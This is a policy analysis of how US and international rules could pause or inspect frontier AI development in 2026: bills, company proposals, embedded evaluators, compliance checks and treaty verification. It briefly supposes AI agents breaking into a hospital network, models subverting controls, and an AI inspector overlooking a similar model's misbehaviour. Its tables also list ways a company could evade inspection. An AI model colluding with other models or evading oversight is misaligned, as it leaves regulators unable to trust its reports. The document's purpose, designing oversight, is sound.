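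The companies that signed the White House Accord of September 2026 made commitments, but the Accord creates no new legal powers. They agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems do what their designers intended. They also said they would work to ensure that their tools don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor these commitments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the Accord but argued that a single company backing out could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

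Voluntary promises can sometimes have legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has long used this power against firms that broke their published privacy policies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. If a company advertised that independent auditors had checked its models and none had, the commission might have a case. But it would be punishing a false statement, which is an indirect way to stop a dangerous model.

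### Bills in Congress, and what they do to state law

Any bill still pending in December 2026 will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

The toughest bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal regulations are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A court would have to decide whether a model surpasses human abilities if it proves theorems better than any professor but misreports its own work. The pause would be easier to enforce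 because officials could apply it without settling that question.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also published a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. Amodei supports three other bills, the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) describes them as strengthening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. These three bills could slow foreign rivals but would not let an official stop a training run in the United States.

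In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order meant to block state AI regulation, but only Congress or a court can set aside state statutes. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to do so. Its framework would still let states enforce general laws on fraud and child protection, but they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026) quotes it. That wording would rule out state limits on training or automated research, the activities that no federal power covers either. WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) notes that House Republican leaders endorsed the framework but that a bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate.

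| Proposal | Who could stop a company, and when | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | Nobody; no power to block a model | Override laws on AI development |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Nobody; testers can recommend changes | Override laws on the same frontier risks |
| Draft bill that Anthropic promoted, October | Government, if catastrophic harm is imminent | Override certain AI laws |
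| Amodei's essay, November | Government, if training, internal use or release poses an unacceptable risk | States may be stricter |
| Altman and Brockman's essay, November | Nobody named; companies would agree on limits | Doesn't address them |

Khan's main worry about overriding state law is that it would leave a period when neither state nor federal rules work. Congress can cancel SB 53 with one sentence of legislation, but the federal replacement depends on tests and definitions that would take years to develop. She points to the 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. A simple fix would be to keep state laws in force until the federal agency has published its standards and completed, say, ten evaluations under them.

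### Amodei's package and OpenAI's limits

Amodei's five principles would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and the government can block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
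3. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides, before it uses a much stronger model to improve future ones.
5. The government can block training or deployment when a model passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

The first and third principles mostly give officials information, and European and Californian law already covers part of the first. The others would need new law in every jurisdiction in the table above. The second requires a judgment about whether one model is too dangerous. The fifth would be the hardest to write because it compares growth in capability with growth in safety, and nobody has a unit for growth in safety. Amodei considered limits on computing power for this purpose but preferred thresholds, according to UA.News. He gives no values for the thresholds and would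 leave them to a qualified agency such as CAISSI, which would need a director and much more funding.

The power over training is a recent addition to Amodei's proposals. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government be able to block or reverse only a model's deployment, and only for four named risks. It also said that AI models might, perhaps soon, look more like nuclear materials and call for tougher measures. A statute that copied the June proposal would have been out of date by Amodei's own standards within six months.

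Critics doubt that Anthropic will support its chief executive's ideas. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the chief executive's essay but says the only federal bill Anthropic has backed, the October draft, did none of what the essay describes. One of Anthropic's top lobbyists has since promised to revise that draft. Bullock proposes that someone write a strong bill and see whether Anthropic supports it publicly, which seems a fair test. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, objects to the proposals themselves because he thinks they would still allow AI progress to accelerate dramatically.

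In "People must remain in control of the future", Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could end up beyond human control if people can't understand it. So they want to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limit could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, starting with proof that humans can still monitor the model, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

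OpenAI has proposed limiting how far AI can surpass people, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI wants standards that suit different technical approaches and apply consistently, and it concedes in Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) that interpreting the criteria will take some judgement. Its preferred measure, perplexity, is also an awkward basis for a limit relative to people. Language models have been better than humans at predicting the next token for years, so by that measure they have already passed the limit.

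Whatever its motive, a pact among the leading AI companies not to build anything smarter could look like an agreement between competitors to hold back their products, which antitrust law restricts. The companies would be much safer legally if Congress exempted such pacts or an agency set the limit itself. Either step would give the government the role that Altman and Brockman leave open.

### Would the rules protect the biggest companies?

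In 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators, that is, to get rules written in its favour. In Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam makes a similar complaint about Amodei's plan. He argues that if only companies with large legal teams can comply, the existing leaders get to write the rules and shut out new competitors.

Exempting small companies from the testing requirement would solve part of the problem of its unequal burden. But Khan compares the requirement to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion pays 0.04 percent of its revenue, while one with revenue of $500 million pays 4 percent. The government could remove most of that difference by funding the tests with a levy proportional to revenue.

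The choice of restriction affects whether smaller companies can catch up. If officials froze each company's research compute at 10 percent of its 2026 level, a leader that used 100 units would keep 10, a challenger that used 10 would keep 1, and a company founded in 2027 would get nothing. The law would then fix the companies' ranking. A cap on the share of its compute that each company can use for research would let a challenger catch up by buying more chips, and a waiting period would delay every company by the same number of days. A regulator that still chose a freeze would have to give newcomers a minimum allowance.

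The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation of regulatory capture. He argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and are wary of the industry. This is reassuring about how a law gets passed, but less so about what happens ten years later, when few people are watching and the agency's best-informed contacts all work for the companies. Khan notes that an agency free to update its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. She proposes using the ordinary procedure of US administrative law, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone and gives reasons for each change. This procedure is slow, so a law would need a separate route for emergencies.

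Westover and his colleague Nathan Sheffield worry about a different kind of capture, in which companies carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Levies, minimum allowances and an inspector's independence don't help with that.

### Could officials abuse a power to stop a company?

The June order against Fable and Mythos came without a written standard or an independent appeal. A government could use the same power to punish a company that criticised it, or to help a rival whose owner had better connections. Amodei acknowledges this danger and wants protections against favouritism.

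A defined procedure would require officials to name the risk, the evidence and the fix that would end the restriction. Officials could still invent evidence, but they would have to put it in writing, where a court could examine it. Appeals should go to people the president can't dismiss at will, and not to an agency that informally answers to the White House. Britain's emergency law is a useful model because its orders take effect at once but lapse within days unless someone else approves them.

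Restrictions that apply equally to all companies leave the least room for favouritism, and they suit limits on speed, such as waiting periods and compute caps. But if one company's agents break into a hospital's network, shutting down its competitors' agents as well would do needless harm. The law could therefore require that limits on speed cover all frontier companies, and allow orders against a single company only after a specific incident or failed test at that company.

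Some companies will ask for compensation if an order turns out to have been unnecessary. Paying it would make officials more careful, probably too careful. If officials acted at the 2 percent risk worked out earlier, 49 orders in 50 would look unnecessary afterwards. Compensation makes more sense where a court finds that officials acted in bad faith or ignored the procedure.

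## Checking that companies comply

An order to stop does little unless officials can check whether the company has stopped. Nearly all the evidence is on the company's own computers, and the company could alter any single record. An inspector should therefore compare records that different people keep for different reasons. An electricity supplier, for example, bills a data centre for its power use and gains nothing by hiding a training run.

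| Restriction | What an inspector would look at | Likeliest evasion | Sign that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training runs | Job schedules for each cluster of chips, and power use | Labelling the run as customer service | Steady full power day and night, while customer traffic rises and falls |
| Research compute cap | Records of what each job was for, and customers' bills | Recording research as work for customers | More chip-hours than the billed work needs |
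| Waiting period | Filed fingerprints of the models that researchers use | Passing the new model's work to researchers through an exempt safety team | Research code that came from the safety team's accounts |
| Limits on agents' access | Network and credential logs | A connection that bypasses the monitored gateway | More traffic leaving the building than the gateway recorded |
| Release gate | Test records, with the tested model's fingerprint | Selling a different version, or repeating a test until the model passes | A fingerprint that doesn't match, or computing time for tests the company never submitted |

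The 52-day training run worked out earlier would draw about 28 megawatts throughout, if each of its 20,000 chips needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. That is hard to hide, but inspectors can't reliably detect reinforcement learning from power use. A model producing practice attempts uses chips in much the same way as a model answering customers, so inspectors have to find out whether the outputs went to customers or back into training.

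To check that a company is observing a waiting period, the inspector should calculate the model's fingerprint from the copy that is running, because the company could hand over a file of an older model. The inspector can't rely on model names either. According to The Indian Express, METR knew Anthropic's unreleased models by codenames that differed from the company's internal ones, so METR couldn't have looked them up in a job schedule. For agents, the inspector can match each use of a password to the task that needed it. If an agent read patient records during a coding test, for example, the company should explain why.

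### Evaluators inside the company

Computer records often don't show why someone did something, but an evaluator embedded in the company can ask them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Outside testers used to have far weaker rights. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit, because METR had signed confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

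In September, Amodei and Altman both promised outside evaluators employee-like access. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose work it pays for directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture may be big enough not to depend on Anthropic, but as a business partner it still has a reason to soften its criticism.

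METR is a better test of the idea. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models. In October, six of its staff began work at Anthropic with company laptops and office space. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with only METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

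On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own arrangements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It gave Apollo much narrower terms than METR has at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Agreed claims about whether models subvert controls, for specified models and periods |
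| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves the staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Publishing | No prior approval; Anthropic can remove only narrow categories, such as customer data | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence |

Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. These explanations show readers where evidence is missing, but an official deciding whether to punish a company would also need the evidence itself.

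The other three have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that it has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will examine the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme but says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

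Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

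### What METR saw

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models was separate from the embedded programme and had weaker publication terms. METR writes that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and that METR could disclose only that removals had happened and whether its findings depended on the removed information.

METR's staff saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power that went into each, and forecasts for future models, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary. They also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes them as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which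 an outsider with only that version could not have found out.

METR didn't get to check how Anthropic divides its computing power, and it concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. A law should guarantee that officials see everything the evaluators see, even if the published report omits some of it.

Inspectors would also need enough staff. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks and expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up. METR's study took about 28 working weeks, mostly to answer one question. If inspectors put five questions of that size to each of five companies every quarter, they would need more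 than 50 full-time staff. The government's testing centre probably couldn't pay for a team like that with its present $10 million, but it could with the $84 million or more a year that IFP wants it to have.

### Inspectors, auditors, whistleblowers and AI

Government inspectors can demand information a company would rather withhold, if a law gives them that power. The AI Futures Project notes that a US agency able to compel audits might require an act of Congress. A lawsuit is slower, but it lets a state seek internal messages that OpenAI's invited assessors never see. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents that he says showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

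Licensed private auditors are easier to recruit at market salaries. The AI Futures Project compares them to the firms that certify ships. Whoever pays them should also pay for their security, since an auditor with access to several companies is an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed this year that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and, in a separate incident, had probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

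Whistleblowers know things that inspectors would not think to ask about, such as an instruction to relabel research jobs. A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If 20 engineers know and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. If three know, it is 14 percent. Automated research could weaken this check because a company would need fewer people to break the rules. Rewards and legal protection would raise the chance that each person speaks up.

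AI can help review the large volume of records. The July agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about five working weeks to read them. METR has already used AI for data analysis, which took most of the free tokens it got from Anthropic. IFP describes a more ambitious version, in which an AI inspector reads a company's secrets, reports only whether the company broke the rules, and then has its memory wiped.

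It is hard to find an AI inspector that both the regulator and the company can trust. A model from the company under inspection might overlook misbehaviour by a similar model, either on its own or because the company trained it to. An auditor could plant false records and measure how many the AI finds, although a model that recognises the test might search harder than usual. For now, AI seems useful for picking out which records people should read, but much less useful for concluding that a company has complied.

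### Attestation, proofs and network taps

Hardware attestation gives an inspector a signed record of the software a chip is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When software loads, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs that fingerprint with the key. An inspector can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of an approved program, without seeing the company's data.

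Recent chips offer confidential computing, a feature that keeps data private while the chip works on it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says this feature already allows some checks. A developer and an evaluator could agree on test code, run it on the developer's secret model with the evaluator's secret questions, and learn only the results. The board doubts that the feature would withstand every government's attempts to break it. A company regulated in its own country is a less formidable opponent than a government, and the AI Futures Project thinks companies probably wouldn't physically tamper with their chips. But companies could leave some chips out of the scheme, so inspectors would still have to count the chips.

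A company can use a cryptographic proof to show that it performed a calculation correctly while keeping the model's weights secret. Researchers have done this for fairly small models. Producing the proof takes far more computing power than the calculation itself, which rules it out for a frontier training run.

Spot checks take less work than checking every job. The company files digital fingerprints of each job's inputs and outputs before it knows which jobs the inspector will choose. The inspector then reruns a random sample on trusted machines and compares the results. If 5 percent of the jobs are falsely reported, about 60 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Different chips can round numbers slightly differently, so the inspector has to allow small discrepancies, and a company might try to hide something within them.

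A network tap copies or measures the traffic on a cable. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly, but a small group of chips can answer a customer. Heavy traffic between groups that are supposed to be serving customers would therefore raise suspicion that they were training a model. Taps could expose customers' private requests unless they recorded only the volume of traffic. They wouldn't catch a company that used small groups of chips to generate training data.

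| Tool | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Job schedules, electricity bills and network logs | In everyday use |
| Attestation through confidential computing | In commercial use; suitable for some checks now |
| Cryptographic proofs | Demonstrated on small models |
| Spot checks by rerunning jobs | Demonstrated in small experiments |
| Tamper-detecting power meters and network taps for AI clusters | Proposed as additions to existing data centres |
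| Chips that enforce a FLOP limit | Proposed |
| Data centres that rival governments build and guard together | Proposed |

IFP considers none of the specialised tools mature and reports that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues for building limits into the chips but acknowledges that the hardware changes aren't ready. Some experts consulted by the UN board expected such hardware for checks between states to be mass-produced within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought this impossible. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may already be enough for domestic companies, so a regulator dealing with them needn't wait to find out which experts are right.

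### Inspecting a company under a 70 percent rule

The earlier company with 500,000 chips has 360 million chip-hours a month. It must give customers at least 252 million of them and may use up to 18 million for capability research. This month it reports 256 million for customers, 90 million for safety and 14 million for capability research.

The inspector starts with the electricity bill. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 360 million chip-hours should use about 504 million kilowatt-hours. A bill for 560 million would suggest 40 million undeclared chip-hours, more than twice the company's research allowance. In this case, the bill is close to 504 million kilowatt-hours.

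Next, the inspector watches a random sample of servers for a day and finds that each chip produces 3 million tokens an hour on average. Bills and records of free accounts show that customers received 762 trillion tokens. Dividing that total by the hourly rate gives 254 million chip-hours, or 70.6 percent, so the company appears to comply. But a 3 percent error in the measured speed would change the result by nearly 8 million chip-hours, enough to hide a 50 percent increase in capability research. The inspector should therefore repeat the measurement on different days and also check the research jobs directly.

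Suppose that one customer, a start-up, bought 18 million of those chip-hours. It had the model solve programming problems, kept the correct solutions and sent them back for the company to train on. The tokens were real and the start-up paid its bills, so none of the checks described so far would detect this. If those hours are counted as capability research, customers got 236 million chip-hours, or 65.6 percent, and capability research got 32 million instead of 14 million.

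The first clue might be that the start-up spends far more than its sales or investors could cover. The inspector should look for money going back to it as a data licence, a rebate or an investment. The company should also have to record where each set of training data came from, so that an auditor could compare fingerprints of passages in that data with fingerprints of the answers the start-up received. Rewording the answers would defeat this comparison, and the inspector would then have to rely on the payments, the staff and their messages. An evaluator working on Apollo's terms couldn't read the Slack messages arranging the deal.

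In some cases, the start-up will publish its solutions and the company will collect them along with millions of other web pages, without any arrangement between the two. A ban on buying such data wouldn't cover this, but the rule could also require the company to filter out its own models' answers where it can recognise them.

A fine alone would leave the company with a better model, so the regulator could also deduct the excess chip-hours from the company's next research allowance. The company used 32 million chip-hours but was entitled to 18 million. Deducting the extra 14 million would leave it 4 million for the following month.

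## Rivals abroad and an international agreement

American inspectors can't enter a data centre in China, so people who oppose slowing down argue that limits on American companies would give the lead to Chinese ones. Kumari (2026) quotes President Trump's version of the argument, "whoever wins AI wins", in *AI slow down*.

### How long the lead is

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, measured by public release dates. American companies often use their best models in-house for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk estimates that the true lead is about two months longer.

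ChinaTalk's other figure, that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely, builds on IFP's comparison of computing power. The top American companies have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation closes half of that lead, which leaves roughly the gap that Epoch observes. There is little evidence for IFP's estimate, and the figures fit less well once the two months of in-house use are added to the observed gap. If the real gap is nine months, then either following American work closes only about four months of the lead, or the lead without it would be more than 15 months.

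American companies have recently made distillation harder, which gives a rough test of how much it matters. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of such safeguards. This supports the idea that Chinese developers rely heavily on following American ones. But the article's sources are anonymous, and Z.ai meanwhile released a smaller model that it says matches models several times its size. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, denies that its gains came from distillation.

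The safeguards conceal a model's reasoning, but a customer who uses the model as a coding agent still sees the actions it takes. Chinese developers can train on those actions and run the code to check that it works. In ChinaTalk's assessment, they have followed most closely in coding. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automated AI research and for hacking.

### What limits on research would cost

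ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' compute, or their use of AI in research, would cost a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. IFP's figures allow a rough check. Sixteen is four doublings, so if 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months:

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

The table assumes that both countries' companies now spend the same share of their compute on research, and that only the Americans cut theirs.

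| American research compute after the limit | Ratio to Chinese research compute | Lead if nobody could follow | Lead if following wins back half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 50 percent | 8 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 25 percent | 4 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 10 percent | 1.6 | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

So ChinaTalk's conclusion looks right for a moderate limit but doubtful for the AI Futures Project's compute shares, which would cut research compute by about 90 percent. The lead wouldn't shrink to these figures immediately, because American companies would keep the models they already have and Chinese companies would need time to train better ones.

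It is also uncertain how long the United States could halt before China caught up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. Catching up would take longer than the lead because Chinese developers would have no new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk's figures imply between 7 months, if following American work helped Chinese developers all the way, and 13 or 14 months, if it didn't help at all. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect only around six months. On all of these estimates, the United States would keep its lead through a three-month halt but lose it during a two-year halt.

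The answer also depends on how fast American companies would otherwise be moving. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before. If Chinese models are still improving at the old pace, American companies could slow to that pace without losing ground. But Chinese research may be accelerating too, in which case American companies would lose ground by slowing that much.

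A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would shorten the American lead over China by roughly two months, if China had no such rule and Lifland's modelled delay is right. A nine-month wait would be much more serious, because American researchers would have to work with models at least nine months old, about as good as the ones Chinese researchers already have. The Americans could still run many more copies. Restricting agents' access to networks would hardly affect the lead, because training and research would continue.

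### What delayed releases would cost

According to ChinaTalk, a hold on releases might even widen the true gap rather than leave it unchanged. Either outcome depends on Chinese developers learning mainly from commercially available models. If the new safeguards against distillation work, these developers already learn less from such models, so a hold would deprive them of less. A hold also would not prevent the theft of weights or stop research ideas from spreading through gossip and blog posts.

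A six-month hold would temporarily narrow the gap between the best American and Chinese models that anyone can buy, even if the true gap stayed the same. Chinese developers could continue learning from older American models, and if they kept up their pace, the public gap would fall from about seven months to about one. Many people would take that as proof that the United States had lost its lead. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue, though it doubts that Chinese companies would gain all of it.

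The public gap also matters for defence. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls American AI companies "our shield" against foreign models. A hold would weaken that defence unless banks and software firms got the new models early.

### Lengthening the lead, and spending it

A government can also slow its rival. Since 19 November, a US rule has required a licence to supply chips to any overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rented capacity makes up a fifth of China's computing power and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. Losing that third would raise the American advantage in training compute from 16 times to 24 times. By the formula above, that would add just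 under two months to the lead, before accounting for any following. ChinaTalk's six-month figure is for a lead in compute, which seems to be why it is so much longer.

The effect on some companies could be large. Moonshot trains on rented foreign chips, and The Business Times reports that the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all those chips. But the effect depends on enforcement. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) notes that some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that officials will decide case by case. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA interviewed, thinks 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, the rule will cause a shorter delay than now appears likely.

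A longer lead helps safety only if the government is willing to give up some of it. Amodei wrote in September that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible so that they have room to slow down. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

Qian argues that no lead over China will feel large enough to people who worry about it, because they switch between measures. When China is behind on capability, they point to its engineers, electricity or data. She thinks none of these would matter much during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace missing chips. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still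 at US institutions in 2025.

She also points out that one popular way to widen the lead is to push American AI forward, including through recursive self-improvement. That would speed up the research that pacing is supposed to slow, in the hope of slowing it later.

Her argument is partly about psychology, and officials could reply that they have good reason to want a margin when estimates of the lead range from four months to nine. But that uncertainty is a reason to set a cautious threshold rather than none. A law could, for instance, loosen the research compute cap if an independent estimate of the gap falls below four months. The threshold might be wrong, but officials couldn't quietly raise it every year.

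### Two designs for an agreement

If both countries slowed down, neither would have to give up any lead over the other. People have been drafting treaties to coordinate such a slowdown for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

The agreement that Scher and his MIRI colleagues propose has the most exact limits:

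| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |

The upper limit on training compute is low enough that nobody could legally train DeepSeek-R1 again, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could still use existing models.

The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s' worth of chips (about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. Member states would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and check how the monitored sites use them. Inspectors would need continuing physical access until engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms that can do some of the monitoring on the chip itself.

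Research bans would cover work that advances general AI towards superintelligence, or that would make the agreement harder to verify. Developers of narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, could carry on. The ban is necessary because better methods weaken any compute limit, just as they weaken domestic ceilings. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the rate used earlier, a limit would be more than three billion times too high after 20 years. The trend probably won't continue that long, but negotiators can't ignore it when drafting a treaty meant to last for decades.

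The United States and China would lead an executive council. Sanctions for violations would start with diplomacy and economic pressure and could escalate to disrupting a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that some of the powers could help authoritarian governments. They also say the political will doesn't exist yet, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building.

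The AI Futures Project's "AI 2040: Plan A" proposes a pause of a couple of years, whereas the MIRI agreement could last for decades. Lifland would accept either design. A shorter pause needs less protection against new methods, but it works only if researchers can learn how to build advanced AI safely in that time. Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough.

### What one country could check in another

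Unlike a domestic regulator, a foreign inspector can examine only what the treaty allows, and the host government will suspect the inspector of spying. Some of the restrictions in the earlier sections would therefore work much better than others in an agreement between states.

| Restriction | Could a foreign state check it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Yes, at declared sites, if inspectors can reach the chips | Undeclared sites |
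| Research compute cap | Only partly | Inspectors would need to know what each job was for |
| Ban on certain research | Weakly, through interviews, whistleblowers and spies | Small experiments leave few traces |
| Waiting period | Hardly, unless inspectors can fingerprint running models | The host would have to reveal which models its researchers use |
| Limits on agents' access | Hardly | Outsiders see little until an agent breaks out |
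| Release gate | The date, yes; the tests, only if the host shares them | A state could approve its own company's model after weak tests |

The research ban is a bit easier to check than it sounds. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so states could interview many of them. Inspectors could also check that the permitted medium-sized training runs use only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research.

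Before a dangerous model exists, states mainly have to check that nobody is training one. Once one exists, they also have to control how people run it, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

### Computing centres that nobody declares

Low limits need very good detection. At the chip speeds used earlier, the 16 H100s that anyone may keep privately would pass the lower limit in under three weeks. They would take about five years to reach the upper limit of 10^24 operations, so the exemption is fairly safe there. But about 320 chips could exceed the upper limit in 90 days while drawing about 450 kilowatts, roughly a sixtieth of the power of the 28-megawatt run described earlier.

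Suppose a country owns chips equal to a million H100s and declares 99 percent of them. The 10,000 it hides could perform 10^24 operations in about three days and 10^26 in less than ten months. A treaty with a limit of 10^26 could therefore work for a while despite a few hidden warehouses, but one with a limit of 10^24 couldn't. The higher limit, however, would allow very capable models.

Scher and colleagues would look for hidden chips by combining supply-chain records, monitoring of power use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They reject tracking only new chips, though it would be easier, because the old ones could still be enough to train a dangerous model even if they became a small share of the total. They think governments probably don't have large secret sites today but might build them as they recognize AI's value. It would therefore make sense to start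 counting chips well before anyone agrees on a limit.

### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that they would hold their next exchange by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes statements in which both governments promise a channel for reporting incidents. The statements match closely, except that China's uses "AI" where the American one uses "Super Intelligence".

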